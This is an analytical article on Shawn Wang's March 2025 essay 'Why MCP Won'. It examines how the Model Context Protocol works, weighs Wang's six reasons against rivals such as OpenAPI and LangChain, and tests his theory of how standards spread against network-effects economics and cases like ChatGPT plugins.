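# Shawn Wang's "Why MCP Won" and his account of how agent standards form

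## The Model Context Protocol and the February 2025 workshop

Shawn Wang published the essay "Why MCP Won" in March 2025 in Latent Space, the newsletter he edits. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched it in November 2024. By then, several firms and open-source projects had spent about two years trying to set the standard way of connecting AI agents to other software. (An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again.) Wang declared MCP "already the presumptive winner" of that contest. He meant it was a de facto standard, one that holds because most people use it, not because a standards body or law requires it. He gave six reasons, roughly in order of importance.

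Wang, known online as swyx, hosts the Latent Space podcast and co-founded AI Engineer, which runs conferences for programmers who build products on AI models. AI Engineer's website profile, *swyx*, lists earlier jobs at Netlify, Amazon Web Services, Temporal and Airbyte, where he helped outside programmers learn and use each company's tools. He had first-hand experience of promoting developer standards. He also had a stake in this story, since the workshop that prompted the essay took place at his conference and he invests in AI and developer-tool companies.

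### What the protocol does

A language model can work only with the text and data that an application gives it. To let a model read a calendar or file a bug report, a programmer has to write an integration, the code that connects one application to one service. Suppose 10 AI applications each need to work with 50 services. Without a shared protocol, programmers must write 10 × 50 = 500 integrations. A shared protocol reduces this to 10 + 50 = 60 implementations, because each application and each service implements it once. Adding an eleventh application then requires one more implementation instead of 50 more integrations. Engineers call this the M×N problem, and a shared protocol solves it by reducing M×N integrations to M+N implementations.

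The saving depends on how many applications adopt the protocol. If all 50 services adopt it but only one application does, the other nine still need 450 custom integrations, and the total comes to 501, slightly more than before. If five applications adopt it, the total falls to 305. Wang likewise wrote that a standard of this kind is immensely valuable "IF they can get critical mass".

In MCP, the client is the part of an AI application that makes requests, and the server exposes a tool or data source to it. At first, the server was usually a small program on the user's own computer. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for Mac and Windows, starts servers as processes and exchanges messages with them in a simple format called JSON-RPC. A GitHub server, for example, turns a request from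 the client into a call to GitHub and passes back the answer.

The three main things a server can offer are tools, resources and prompts. Mahesh Murag of Anthropic, who led the workshop at Wang's conference, sorted them by who decides when to use them. In *Building (Agents) with Model Context Protocol*, Murag (2025) explained that the model controls tools. The server describes an operation, such as searching a database or writing a file, and the model decides when to call it. This suits cases where nobody can say in advance when the call will be useful. If a database lookup should happen every time, the application can make the call itself.

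The application controls how resources are used. These are data such as files, images or structured text. Claude Desktop shows them as attachments for the user to pick, while another application might attach the relevant ones automatically. A client can also subscribe to a resource so that the server notifies it of changes. Prompts are ready-made templates that the user controls. In Murag's example, from the code editor Zed, a user types a short command and the number of a proposed code change, and the server expands this into full instructions for the model.

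Tools alone could have handled much of this. Murag argued for the division because an application should not have to route every decision through the model. In practice, most developers used tools and ignored the rest. In an interview with Wang and his co-host for Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), the protocol's two creators estimated that tool calling made up more than 95% of integrations, and they wished more clients would support resources and prompts. Their own first implementation was a prompt that let a user pull a crash report into the conversation before the model did anything.

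### A demonstration with GitHub and Asana

Murag showed how the parts fit together using a chore that most software teams know. Claude Desktop was the client. It connected to one server for GitHub, where programmers store code and track reported problems ("issues"), and another for Asana, a task manager.

Murag gave Claude the address of a code repository and asked for its issues. Claude picked the GitHub server's tool for listing issues, and the client sent the request and received the list. Claude then summarised and ranked the issues, using other context it had in the application. Next Murag asked it to add the high-priority ones to an Asana project. Claude first called Asana tools to find the right workspace and project, then created the tasks.

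Nobody had written a GitHub-to-Asana integration. The two servers came from different builders and exchanged data only through the client, while the model worked out the order of the steps. A third server could have joined the same conversation without any change to the first two. The drawback is that large amounts of data also have to pass through the client. Murag acknowledged that MCP had no built-in way for one server to send data directly to another.

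### Origin and launch

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began work on the protocol at Anthropic around July 2024. Soria Parra had joined a few months earlier to build tools for the company's own programmers. He told Latent Space that he kept copying text between Claude Desktop, which he liked but could not extend, and his code editor, which could reach his files but lacked Claude Desktop's features. He recognised this as an M×N problem and connected it to the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which was involved in an internal project he was working on at the time and which was later abandoned.

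Microsoft created LSP to solve the same problem in code editors. Before it, each editor's makers had to build support for every programming language themselves, so an editor might handle one language well and another poorly. With LSP, one team writes a good language server and any compatible editor can use it. Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers adopted LSP's JSON-RPC message format and its principle that either side can send requests to the other. They also read programmers' complaints about LSP and departed from it in places. They aimed to be "boring" about the underlying mechanics and save their effort for deciding what a server should offer.

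The two then spent several slow months on groundwork, including writing software kits in several programming languages. An early version appeared in Zed, under another name, about six weeks before the release. Enthusiasm within Anthropic grew quickly at a hackathon shortly before launch, where one employee connected Claude to a 3D printer. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) made the protocol public on 25 November. The company released the specification, support for local servers in Claude Desktop, and ready-made servers for systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. It named the payments company Block among the early adopters, and said that toolmakers including Zed, Replit and Sourcegraph were working with the protocol.

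Wang writes that the launch went decently and a flurry of companies added support, but interest then died down until the February conference. He had not expected much because he had watched many would-be universal standards come and go, and because Anthropic had first presented this one as a way to write local integrations for Claude Desktop, an app he thought few AI engineers had even downloaded.

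Theodora Chu, Anthropic's product manager for the protocol, remembered the same months somewhat differently. In the account Chu (2025) gave in *MCP*, a talk at a later AI Engineer conference, outside developers were lukewarm from the start, without an early flurry of interest, and asked why anyone needed another protocol when models could already call tools. Chu said the next big push came when the code editor Cursor adopted MCP and other coding tools followed. Chu's timeline does not include a conference workshop. In both accounts, the launch alone was not enough to make the protocol succeed, but they give different explanations for its success.

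### The workshop in New York

Wang's team had not planned to make an MCP session a centrepiece. He wrote in Latent Space that a chance conversation with Barry Zhang of Anthropic led them to book Murag, who worked on the company's Applied AI team. Anthropic had given workshops on prompting at the two previous conferences, and Wang thought the protocol would make "a nice change".

The essay wrongly dates the AI Engineer Summit to 26–27 February. The summit's ticket page lists it as 20–22 February, with the engineering workshops on the last day (AI Engineer, 2025). The video description for *Building Agents with Model Context Protocol* places Murag's session on the workshop day, so it took place on 22 February 2025. In the only other session on MCP, *Multi-Agent Workflows with MCP*, Dan Mason offered to teach participants to build their own client and connect it to a team of agents (Mason, 2025).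 He already called MCP "an emerging standard" in the session description, some weeks before Wang declared that it had won.

Murag spoke for an hour and three-quarters. After the basics and the GitHub demonstration, he turned to agents, which he expected to rely on MCP for access to the outside world. He cautioned that MCP supplies only the connections, and that a separate framework still has to run the loop, manage memory and choose the model. His example used an open-source framework from the company Last Mile AI to split a research job among a researcher, a fact-checker and a report writer. All three agents could fetch pages and use files, but only the first two could search the web. An orchestrating agent planned the work and assigned the steps. The developer only had to specify which servers each agent could use.

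Murag also explained two less familiar features, sampling and composability. Sampling lets a server use the client's model to process text, so the server's author does not need to provide a model. The client can reject these requests and keeps control of cost and privacy. Composability means that one program can be a server to the application above it and a client of the services below it. Murag suggested that hierarchies of agents could be built this way, but he had no established example to show.

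News of an official registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, excited the audience. Until then, developers had found servers in scattered lists, with no good way to tell who had made them. Murag described a planned hosted service that would record where each server lives, who built it, whether anyone had verified the builder, and what had changed between versions. An agent asked to investigate a fault might search the registry for a verified server for Grafana, a monitoring tool, connect to it and continue, even though nobody had set the agent up to use Grafana. The registry's maintainers write on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) that work began that same February, so the registry project was at most three weeks old when Murag described it. They opened a preview on 8 September 2025.

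### What Murag described as unfinished

Permissions were the most serious gap. In another demonstration, Murag connected to a Slack server running on a remote machine. The user approved access in a web browser, the server kept the resulting Slack credential, and the client received only a temporary token for connecting to the server. The application therefore doesn't have to handle passwords for every service, but whoever runs the server holds a credential for the user's account. Murag told the audience to be selective about which servers they trusted. The first authorisation design had no ready-made way for a client to start with narrow access and request more when a task required it, and practices for limiting each agent to the access it needs were still developing. Labels that would let a client distinguish tools that only read data from those that can also change it were under consideration.

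The registry made trust a harder problem, because an agent that finds and installs its own tools might run a stranger's code. Murag was fairly confident that models could choose a relevant tool, but much less confident that anyone could yet vouch for an unfamiliar server. He suggested private registries and lists of approved servers as safeguards.

Another issue was observability, the ability to see what a system is doing. A client has access to its exchange with the server it calls, but if that server calls others, the client receives only what the server's builder chose to report. Errors can build up along such a chain, and MCP does not prevent this, so each program has to check the results it receives before passing them on. Anthropic had a debugging tool called Inspector, but conventions for using such tools were still developing. Updating a working server could also cause problems, because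 a reworded tool description may change how a model behaves even when both sides still follow the protocol. Murag advised treating every new version as untested and running the same evaluations again.

### From workshop to essay

Posts from people in the room spread during the session. Wang attributed this to the registry news and Murag's detailed coverage of the specification. He found it unusual because online audiences rarely sit through such a long workshop. His team rushed out the edited video, and by the time of the essay he counted almost 300,000 "combined views" in a week. He did not say what he had combined, but it was presumably the posts as well as the video, since a month later Latent Space claimed only that the workshop had passed 100,000 views. There was interest outside Wang's circle too. *What Is MCP, and Why Is Everyone* (2025), a community article published on the AI platform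 Hugging Face's website on 17 March, had the word "suddenly" in its headline.

Developers had started building with MCP before the workshop drew attention to it. In *Building Agents with Model Context Protocol*, Murag cited more than 1,100 servers written by the community, as well as official ones from companies such as Cloudflare and Stripe. The lull that Wang remembered was therefore more in discussion than in development. He acknowledged this, writing that the workshop had "merely poured fuel on a fire we already saw spreading". By then people were asking him about MCP twice a day, and he wanted to write down an explanation while the episode was still fresh.

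## The March 2025 essay: six reasons and the rivals compared

In Latent Space, Wang ended most of his six reasons by naming a rival that he thought MCP had beaten for that reason. He called these rivals "not-exactly-equivalent-but-alternative approaches". The qualification matters because several of them do a different job from MCP.

The sixth reason is that MCP started small and changed often. Wang introduces this reason with the principle that a developer tool should have a minimal surface area (few parts to learn), but he accepts that people can disagree about how minimal MCP is. The rest of the essay is for subscribers only, so the last row of the table lists no rival.

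| Wang's reason | Rival | What the rival was |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An "AI-native" version of an old idea | OpenAPI | The established format for describing web APIs |
| | LangChain | An open-source framework for building applications on language models |
| 2. An open standard with a big backer | Composio | A start-up with a platform for building agents |
| | OpenAI function calling | A feature that lets a model ask an application to run a function |
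| 3. Anthropic's standing with developers | Cisco's effort | A project to help agents from different makers find and call one another |
| 4. Descent from LSP | "Unproven" formats | Wang names no product |
| 5. A full set of first-party clients, servers and software kits | Meta's llama-stack | A set of standard interfaces for building and running AI applications |
| 6. A minimal start with frequent updates | – | – |

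### OpenAPI and the "AI-native" argument

An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that one program offers to others. An OpenAPI document lists these operations for a web service, with the address, inputs and reply of each one. Other software can generate instructions or code from the document. Wang wrote that "old school" developers, himself included, would at first find MCP's success confusing. He granted that MCP can do mostly the same things as OpenAPI and older standards such as GraphQL and SOAP, so one would expect the established standard to win.

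An OpenAPI entry and an MCP tool can be very similar in practice. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) compares GitHub's OpenAPI entry for searching code repositories with the matching tool in GitHub's official MCP server. The OpenAPI entry requires search text and has optional settings for sorting the results. The MCP tool takes nearly identical inputs, and when a model calls it, the server just forwards the request to GitHub's existing API.

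Wang attributed MCP's success partly to fashion among developers and partly to its design. He argued that a standard built around patterns that already recur in every agent will "always be more ergonomic" than one designed without agents in mind. He also thought it helped that MCP revised an old idea, because it met a need developers already knew they had. He traced the agent patterns to Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet, which had ranked first on a test of fixing real software bugs, and to the company's guide *Building Effective Agents*. He did not compare how well developers or models performed the same task with each kind of standard, so "always" is a prediction based on the design.

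In April 2025 Wang asked MCP's creators for a definitive answer on MCP versus OpenAPI. They told Latent Space that OpenAPI was a great tool but "too granular" for language models. It describes individual operations, but cannot express ideas such as a file that the user attaches or a template that the user invokes. They had also deliberately made MCP somewhat stateful, so the two sides can remember earlier exchanges in a session. They expected this to become more useful as models worked with audio and video. But they called the two formats complementary. OpenAPI suits publishing a description of a service for models to read, while MCP suits a richer interaction with an AI application. Developers had already built bridges that turn an OpenAPI description into an MCP server, and the creators said the reverse was possible too.

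They guessed in conversation that tool calls made up at least 95% of integrations. If that's right, resources and prompts can't have attracted many adopters. This would weaken the part of the "AI-native" argument that rests on three distinct primitives (tools, resources and prompts), because tools are the primitive that most resembles an OpenAPI operation.

Most official servers were adapters for existing APIs. Mastouri and colleagues traced the code of 114 servers from Anthropic's official list of July 2025. In 87 of them, every tool called the company's existing web API, and in another 14 some tools did, for a total of 88.6% of the sample. The researchers included only companies with a public web API, which raises this figure. It is more telling that 80 of the 87 servers did little more than pass on requests and return the answers. MCP's creators had expected many servers to be wrappers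 like these and considered them a valid use of the protocol.

The complaint that OpenAPI is "too granular" has better support. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, but its MCP server had 51 tools. Slack's API has more than 200, and its MCP server had eight tools. Among the servers that Mastouri and colleagues could match to an OpenAPI document, the median covered 19% of the operations. A model given a complete OpenAPI document would therefore often have to choose among several times as many operations as a typical MCP server offers. In tests that Mastouri and colleagues cite, models' performance fell by 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew.

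But a developer could also shorten an OpenAPI document. The benefit comes from choosing the useful operations, and writing an MCP server gives a developer an occasion to do that. Mastouri and colleagues also converted OpenAPI documents into MCP servers automatically, with one tool for each operation. Of the tools they sampled, 76% worked, rising to 94.2% after automatic repairs to faulty documents, so the documents already contained most of the information a tool needs.

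An ordinary API returns data in fixed fields because another program has to process it. MCP's creators chose to have tools return text or images, reasoning that a model can pick out what it needs from a jumble. Writing for a model also makes a server easier to change. A developer whom Willison (2025) quoted that November described a normal API as a promise to programmers, whose code breaks if the API changes. A model reads an MCP server's tool descriptions afresh each time, so the server's owner can revise them more freely, although Murag warned that a reworded description can change how a model behaves.

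Wang's account of OpenAPI leaves out authentication, which others later put forward as an advantage of MCP. The software engineer Kenton Varda, also quoted by Willison, argued that MCP's big advantage over OpenAPI is its clear rules for authentication. Normally, a developer registers an application in advance with each service it will use. An agent may connect to a service that its developer has never heard of, so MCP lets the client register itself on first contact. The application also keeps the access key away from the model. By June 2026, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, Sean Lynch had suggested that an ideal MCP might be only an authentication gateway. But authentication can't explain the victory that Wang announced, because MCP's comprehensive authorisation rules arrived only with the revision of 26 March 2025, after his essay.

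### LangChain, Composio and function calling

Wang's case against LangChain is about timing. When the first frameworks for language models appeared, developers needed a common way to work with models from different companies, so that was the obvious problem to solve first. In his view, this problem was solved by the time Anthropic designed MCP, so Anthropic could concentrate on the "annoying unsolved problems" of getting the right outside information to a model as it works.

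This explains why MCP is narrower than LangChain, but the two are not substitutes. Developers use LangChain to build the application, including the agent's loop. Murag had told the workshop that MCP leaves this job to a separate framework, so a LangChain agent can also be an MCP client. LangChain lost to MCP only as a way to package connections to outside tools.

Wang called the second reason, a big backer, "perhaps the most depressing for idealists". He won't adopt a start-up's standard if the company's financial future depends on locking developers into it, and he considers a company that seems too big to care about lock-in a safer choice. He wrote that this advantage holds even against projects with tens of thousands of GitHub stars and tens of millions of dollars in venture capital. Composio, the start-up he names, had much less money at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Composio raises $25M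 in funding to ease AI agent development* (2025) put its total funding at about $29 million in July 2025, including the new $25 million, which implies about $4 million before that round. Composio is therefore a weaker test of his argument than a well-funded start-up with a popular standard would have been.

Wang added that an open standard needs a specification, a document exact enough for separate developers to build compatible software. He thought MCP's was "VERY good" and that this alone was enough to beat many open-source frameworks and "arguably" OpenAI function calling, because OpenAI's documentation fell just short of a full specification.

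With function calling, a developer describes some functions to the model, the model replies with the name of a function and the inputs to use, and the application runs it. The model therefore already selects the function, although *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a survey of the protocol and its security, presents MCP as an improvement because the model can select and invoke tools by itself. The two mechanisms differ in where the code runs. An MCP server carries out the operation, so any compatible application can use it, whereas a function written inside one application is available only in that application. An MCP client can still use function calling to offer the server's tools to its model, so the two mechanisms can work together, and the quality of their documentation matters less to the comparison than Wang implies.

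### Anthropic's reputation and Cisco's project

Wang thought that who backed MCP mattered almost as much as how big the backer was. Developers liked Anthropic, and he wrote that its Sonnet models had been "king" among them for almost nine months. He also suggested that MCP favours models that can handle long tool lists, because it makes adding tools easy, and that Anthropic had emphasised this ability more than OpenAI had. He acknowledged that he had no benchmarks to compare the companies. The large losses in the tests that Mastouri and colleagues cite support his premise that the number of tools matters, but they do not show that Anthropic's models handled large numbers of tools better.

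Wang's example of a less beloved backer was "say, Cisco". He did not name a project, but he probably meant AGNTCY, which Cisco announced with LangChain and the AI evaluation company Galileo as fellow maintainers. Cisco dates the launch to 6 March 2025, when interest in MCP was surging. The first specifications were available, and code was due at the end of the month. It was too early to tell whether developers would reject AGNTCY, or whether Cisco's reputation would be the reason if they did.

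AGNTCY also addressed a different problem, connecting agents to one another instead of to tools. Learn Prompting's *AGNTCY* (2025) describes two specifications, one for recording what an agent can do and one for how agents communicate over a network. A developer would search a directory for a suitable agent and connect to it. When the Linux Foundation (2025) took over AGNTCY that July, it said the project worked with MCP and could list MCP servers in its directories.

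### What MCP took from LSP

Wang's fourth reason is that Anthropic adapted MCP from Microsoft's Language Server Protocol. He thought this helped Anthropic avoid mistakes, because it did not have to reopen design questions that others had already settled. He also saw a more specific benefit, "fungibility between clients and servers". Many competing projects came as packages that developers had to build into an application's code. An MCP server runs separately, so a user can add it to a code editor such as Cursor without waiting for the editor's makers to write an integration.

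Later evidence shows this independence. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers. In 18.9% of them, the developers had written their own client layer instead of using an official software kit. One chat application, for example, builds each message itself and sends it straight to the server. This works because the client and server only have to follow the specification.

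Wang also praised the choice of JSON-RPC as the message format, but MCP's creators told Latent Space that the exact bytes exchanged made no difference to them. LSP gave them a safe foundation, but many projects could have borrowed the same one, so LSP helps explain why MCP had no fatal flaw more than why developers wanted MCP.

### First-party software and Meta's llama-stack

Developers could try MCP as soon as it launched. Wang noted that it came with an official client, Claude Desktop, along with software kits for Python and TypeScript and 19 example servers. One server let a model work with files, and another gave it a memory between conversations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, later became the second official client. Wang stressed that all this came from real use by Anthropic's developers, a practice known as "dogfooding".

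The creators' recollections support Wang. Soria Parra wrote the early version for the Zed editor himself. The creators said a developer could build a simple server in about half an hour, often with 100 to 200 lines of code, or give the software kit's code to a model and ask it to write the server. Claude had written many of the example servers. Wang's co-host complained that the Google Maps example server left out some of the data the API returned, and the creators agreed that it should pass everything through.

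Official software became the usual way to build with MCP. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of the applications they studied used an official kit. But their data run to June 2026, long after MCP had become popular, and developers tend to use the official kit for any successful protocol. The figure is therefore evidence that the kits were useful, but not that they caused MCP's success.

Wang contrasted this with "less dogfooded attempts" by other large companies, such as Meta's Llama Stack. He gave no evidence about how much Meta's developers used their own project. Llama Stack also had a much wider scope than MCP, as Meta intended it to standardise the building blocks of AI applications from model training to everyday operation, including safety, memory and evaluation. It later gained built-in support for MCP, according to Red Hat's *Why do we really need Llama Stack when popular frameworks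 like LangChain*, so this supposed rival, like AGNTCY, could work with MCP.

The first five reasons also cannot explain why so many developers started paying attention to MCP when they did. Nearly everything these reasons describe was in place when Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024, yet Wang remembered interest fading until February. Anthropic's reputation and a good design may still explain why developers preferred MCP once they were paying attention.

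### The two non-factors

Wang listed lining up launch partners, such as Zed, Sourcegraph and Replit, as one of two things that "surprisingly did not contribute" to MCP's success. Chu recalled that the big push came when Cursor adopted MCP, which is compatible with Wang's view because Anthropic did not name Cursor as a launch partner. Support from popular applications could still have mattered a great deal, even if the launch-day announcements did not.

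The other was "launching with great documentation", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Wang credits MCP's detailed specification, which defines exactly how the software must behave, with defeating many rivals. He also criticizes OpenAI for incomplete documentation and lists a text file of MCP's documentation among the launch material that supports his fifth reason. His claim works only if "great documentation" means something much narrower than it appears to. He could mean that the specification helped but beginner tutorials did not, yet he treats documentation and specification as the same thing when he criticizes OpenAI.

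### The forecast and what GitHub stars measure

Wang called MCP the "presumptive winner" of the 2023–2025 "agent open standard" wars and predicted, "At current pace, MCP will overtake OpenAPI in July", meaning July 2025. The measure was GitHub stars, as Latent Space made clear a month after the essay, when it announced that MCP had already passed OpenAPI.

A star is a public mark that any GitHub user can give a project by pressing a button, without installing anything. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked developers why they had recently starred a popular project. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked it, 51.1% wanted to find it again and 36.7% had used it or were using it (they could give more than one reason). Of those who answered a second question, 73% said they considered a project's star count before using or contributing to it. A rise in stars is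 therefore some evidence of interest and may bring in more users, but it does not show how many people use the project.

People can also buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) identified about 6 million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Most promoted short-lived malware, but some promoted AI projects. This is a reason to be cautious about star counts in general, not evidence that anyone inflated MCP's. The paper also cites earlier findings that even genuine stars correlate only moderately with use. Researchers still rely on stars because they lack a better measure. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* (2025) used them to estimate the use of 2,874 MCP servers and found that the top ten had 45.7% of the total, but acknowledged that stars do not measure downloads.

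The comparison with OpenAPI has a further weakness. OpenAPI's GitHub project dates from 2014 and contains the text of the specification, which a developer can use through other tools without visiting the page. Star History's *OAI/OpenAPI-Specification* (2026) shows 30,900 stars in April 2026 and a gain of about eight a week. Even if the count was growing several times faster in early 2025, it was still growing so slowly that the date on which MCP passed it depended almost entirely on MCP's growth. Passing it would show that more GitHub users had marked an interest in MCP than in OpenAPI, but not that more software used MCP or that anyone had stopped using OpenAPI, since a company that adds an MCP server usually keeps the web API behind it.

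## Wang's account of how standards form, and its critics

Wang wrote in Latent Space that he wanted his explanation of MCP's success to "serve as a handbook for future standard creation". His six reasons draw on a general theory that he never sets out in one place. Paraphrasing the technology analyst Ben Thompson, he argues that the most important feature of any network is the people already on it. A protocol's value therefore comes from its adoption, and before that it has "very little ex ante value" (value judged in advance). Early adopters are betting on what other developers will do. Well-known developers can influence that bet, so Wang concludes that MCP is valuable "because the AI influencers deem it so".

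Wang draws on Eugene Wei's essay *Status as a Service* to explain why developers bet on a new standard when an older one does much the same job. New developers look for new areas where they can make a name for themselves, since the previous generation has already done so in the old ones. For adoption to continue, developers have to trust the standard's backer, which is why Wang favours one too large to need lock-in. The design also has to avoid mistakes that would drive people away, which is easier when it adapts a protocol that already works.

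In the April 2025 interview on Latent Space, Wang told MCP's creators why demand for such standards keeps returning. He said infrastructure engineers always have many things to connect to many other things, and always respond by putting a "God box" in the middle. He showed them examples from Uber, GraphQL, React and his former employer Temporal. He said everyone who builds a God box then faces the same problems, including composability, authentication and the difference between local and remote use. Murag had listed much the same problems at the workshop. This pattern explains why somebody would build something like MCP and what problems they would then face, but not why developers chose MCP over the alternatives. Wang's theory relies on expectations to explain that choice.

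### Expectations and tipping points

Economists had worked out this part of the theory 40 years earlier. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models companies selling products that become more useful as more people use them. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the buyer's basic valuation and v(y) is the extra value of a network expected to have y users. Buyers first guess the size of each network, and companies then decide how much to sell. An equilibrium is an outcome in which the guesses prove right. If the products don't work together, the same costs and tastes can produce several equilibria, including some in which a single company supplies the whole market because buyers expected it to.

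A small example shows the tipping point. Suppose 10 companies are deciding whether to support a new protocol. Supporting it takes each company 6 units of effort and brings 2 units of benefit for every other company that adopts, so a company that expects three others to adopt expects to break even. If all 10 expect fewer than three, nobody adopts, and if they all expect more than three, everybody adopts and each gains 9 × 2 − 6 = 12 units. Either expectation proves correct. An influential developer who raises everyone's guess from two to four would therefore get the protocol adopted, even if the protocol itself stays the same.

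If a company that adopts the protocol alone also gets 3 units from it, two other adopters are enough, since 3 + 4 is more than 6. If a lone adopter gets 7 units, there is no tipping point, because adopting is worthwhile whatever other companies do.

Wang's phrase "very little ex ante value" means that r is close to zero, which is probably too low for MCP. Soria Parra started it to fix a nuisance in his own work and would have had a use for it even if no other company had adopted it.

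Katz and Shapiro did not model how buyers form their expectations. Wang offers influencers as an explanation, but gives no evidence that they changed many developers' decisions. Posts about a workshop can spread widely among people who never build an MCP server.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied the opposite problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), in which companies may stay with an old standard even when all of them would be better off with a new one. Companies switch if they know that they all prefer the new standard. But if they are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for another to go first, because a company that switches alone loses the old network and may never gain a new one.

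Wang relies on a similar intuition when he asks why OpenAPI did not win. But this kind of inertia was weak, because a company could add an MCP server and keep what it already had. Newer developers also had less work invested in the older standards, which could explain their interest in MCP without any appeal to status.

### Why a large backer might help

Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, offer some support for Wang's claim about backers. They call a company a technology's sponsor if it owns the rights to the technology and will therefore invest in promoting it. A sponsor can accept early losses and recover them once its standard has won. When only one of two rival technologies has a sponsor, the sponsored one has an advantage and may win even if it is inferior. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller*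 reported a laboratory test of this model in 2003. The buyers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the evidence was mixed overall.

In the model, however, a sponsor invests because it expects to profit from the network later, whereas Wang thinks developers trust a big company because it doesn't need that profit. The 1985 paper gives a reason to doubt him. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with good reputations or large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while those with weak reputations or small networks tend to favour it. Anthropic had a strong reputation among developers but a small network, since Wang himself guessed that few of them had Claude Desktop. It may have opened its protocol because it had fewer users to protect, and not because it was too big to need the profit.

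In a later paper that Living Economics summarises, Katz and Shapiro argued that a sponsor can reassure buyers about future prices by opening the market to independent suppliers. They also suggested that IBM's reputation helped its personal computer succeed because it led buyers to expect that success. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's name would have encouraged developers to expect MCP to succeed, and the published specification would have limited what Anthropic could do to them afterwards.

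The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this literature, arguing that familiar arrangements such as ownership and contracts can resolve many of these problems. In the example above, the 10 companies could agree to adopt together. Anthropic's launch partnerships were a modest step toward such an agreement, though Wang considers them a non-factor.

### ChatGPT plugins and the Agent Protocol

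OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, launched in March 2023, are a hard case for the theory. They let ChatGPT use outside services such as Expedia and Instacart, and developers described each service in an OpenAPI document. The plugins had a famous backer, an established format and strong early interest. According to Gizmodo, developers built thousands of them, though OpenAI later put the number in its store at a little over 1,000. OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen in November 2023. *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026) recounts that OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut the system down on 9 April.

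OpenAI kept the OpenAPI format when it replaced plugins with actions. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *I know you have turned off plugins but my personal ones dont work either?* described setting up an action by pasting in a standard OpenAPI document. This weakens a reply Wang could make, that plugins failed because OpenAPI was not "AI-native". If the format had been the main problem, OpenAI would have had good reason to change it.

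Users gave a simpler explanation. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (product-market fit), Willison wrote in June 2023 that he used OpenAI's own browsing and code features every day but had not kept using any outside developer's plugin. He quoted Matt Rickard's view that chat was the wrong interface. People who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and people who don't will struggle to steer the model. In the economists' terms, r was too low, and OpenAI's size could not make up for it.

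Plugins also show a risk that Wang's argument about lock-in leaves out. A start-up may lock developers in because it needs them to survive, but developers can also lose their work when a large company drops a product, which it can do because its survival doesn't depend on them.

The Agent Protocol, by contrast, was open and minimal but had no large backer. The start-up E2B led its development in 2023, and E2B engineer Jakub Novak was its main inventor. Tizkova's *Agent Protocol* described the plan as "starting with a minimal core and iteratively building on it", which is almost exactly Wang's sixth reason for MCP's success. An agent needed to offer only two operations, one to create a task and one to carry out the task's next step. Any program could then run and compare agents from different makers.

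The Agent Protocol's builders tried to create expectations too. In July 2023 they held an online discussion with 26 speakers and, according to E2B's *We discussed the Agent Protocol with the community* (2023), hundreds of listeners. The protocol became the first project of the AI Engineer Foundation, a non-profit. The New Stack's *The AI Engineer Foundation* presents the foundation's vendor-neutral approach as a way to avoid lock-in by a commercial backer. Wang's later essay proposed nearly the opposite remedy, a backer big enough not to care about locking users in.

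In a February 2024 biography, Wang described himself as a co-founder of the foundation. When jakubno (2023) submitted code adding the Agent Protocol to Wang's coding agent, smol developer, Wang accepted it within three days. Despite these connections, he does not name the protocol among the rivals in his first five reasons.

Few others adopted the protocol. The project's own list, copied by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, shows finished support in smol developer and two AutoGPT projects, and unfinished work on two other agents. The protocol's GitHub stars rose from 1,158 in April 2025 to 1,428 by December, but the code had not changed since April, according to Good First Issue's *agi-inc/agent-protocol*.

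This fits Wang's claim that a standard needs a big backer, but it is weak evidence because the Agent Protocol did a different job from MCP. As VIPS's *Agent Protocol* explains, the protocol governs how a person or system operates an agent, while MCP connects tools. There may also have been too few useful agents in 2023 to justify any standard for running them. Tizkova wrote that agents at the time had a long way to go before reaching even 90% reliability.

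### The LangChain debate

*MCP: Flash in the Pan or Future Standard?*, dated 8 March 2025, is a debate about whether MCP would last between two people at LangChain, one of the rivals that Wang said MCP had beaten. Harrison Chase, the company's chief executive, defended MCP, and Nuno Campos, who led its LangGraph project, argued against it.

Chase made a narrow case for MCP as a way to add tools to an agent that you don't control. Someone using Claude Desktop or Cursor cannot rewrite the agent, so a new tool needs some agreed way to connect. This would also help people who know a subject well but can't program. Chase compared MCP to Zapier, a service that links applications such as email and spreadsheets, and expected most of the value to come from many small workflows that nobody would build a polished product for. He said there was "zero chance" he would use MCP if he were writing the agent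 himself.

Campos replied that an agent's instructions, and sometimes its whole structure, have to suit its tools. In LangChain's tests, models failed to call the right tool about half the time, even in agents designed for those tools. Models would presumably do worse with a tool added by a stranger. Chase answered that good servers would come with good descriptions and that models would improve. Campos thought that users' expectations would rise just as fast.

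He also cited the precedent of LangChain's library of 500 interchangeable tools, which had been available for two years and which he had rarely seen anyone use in production. Chase replied that those tools served agent developers, whereas MCP served everyone else. This explains MCP's initial value better than Wang's account does, because it identifies a group with a problem that existing tools did not solve.

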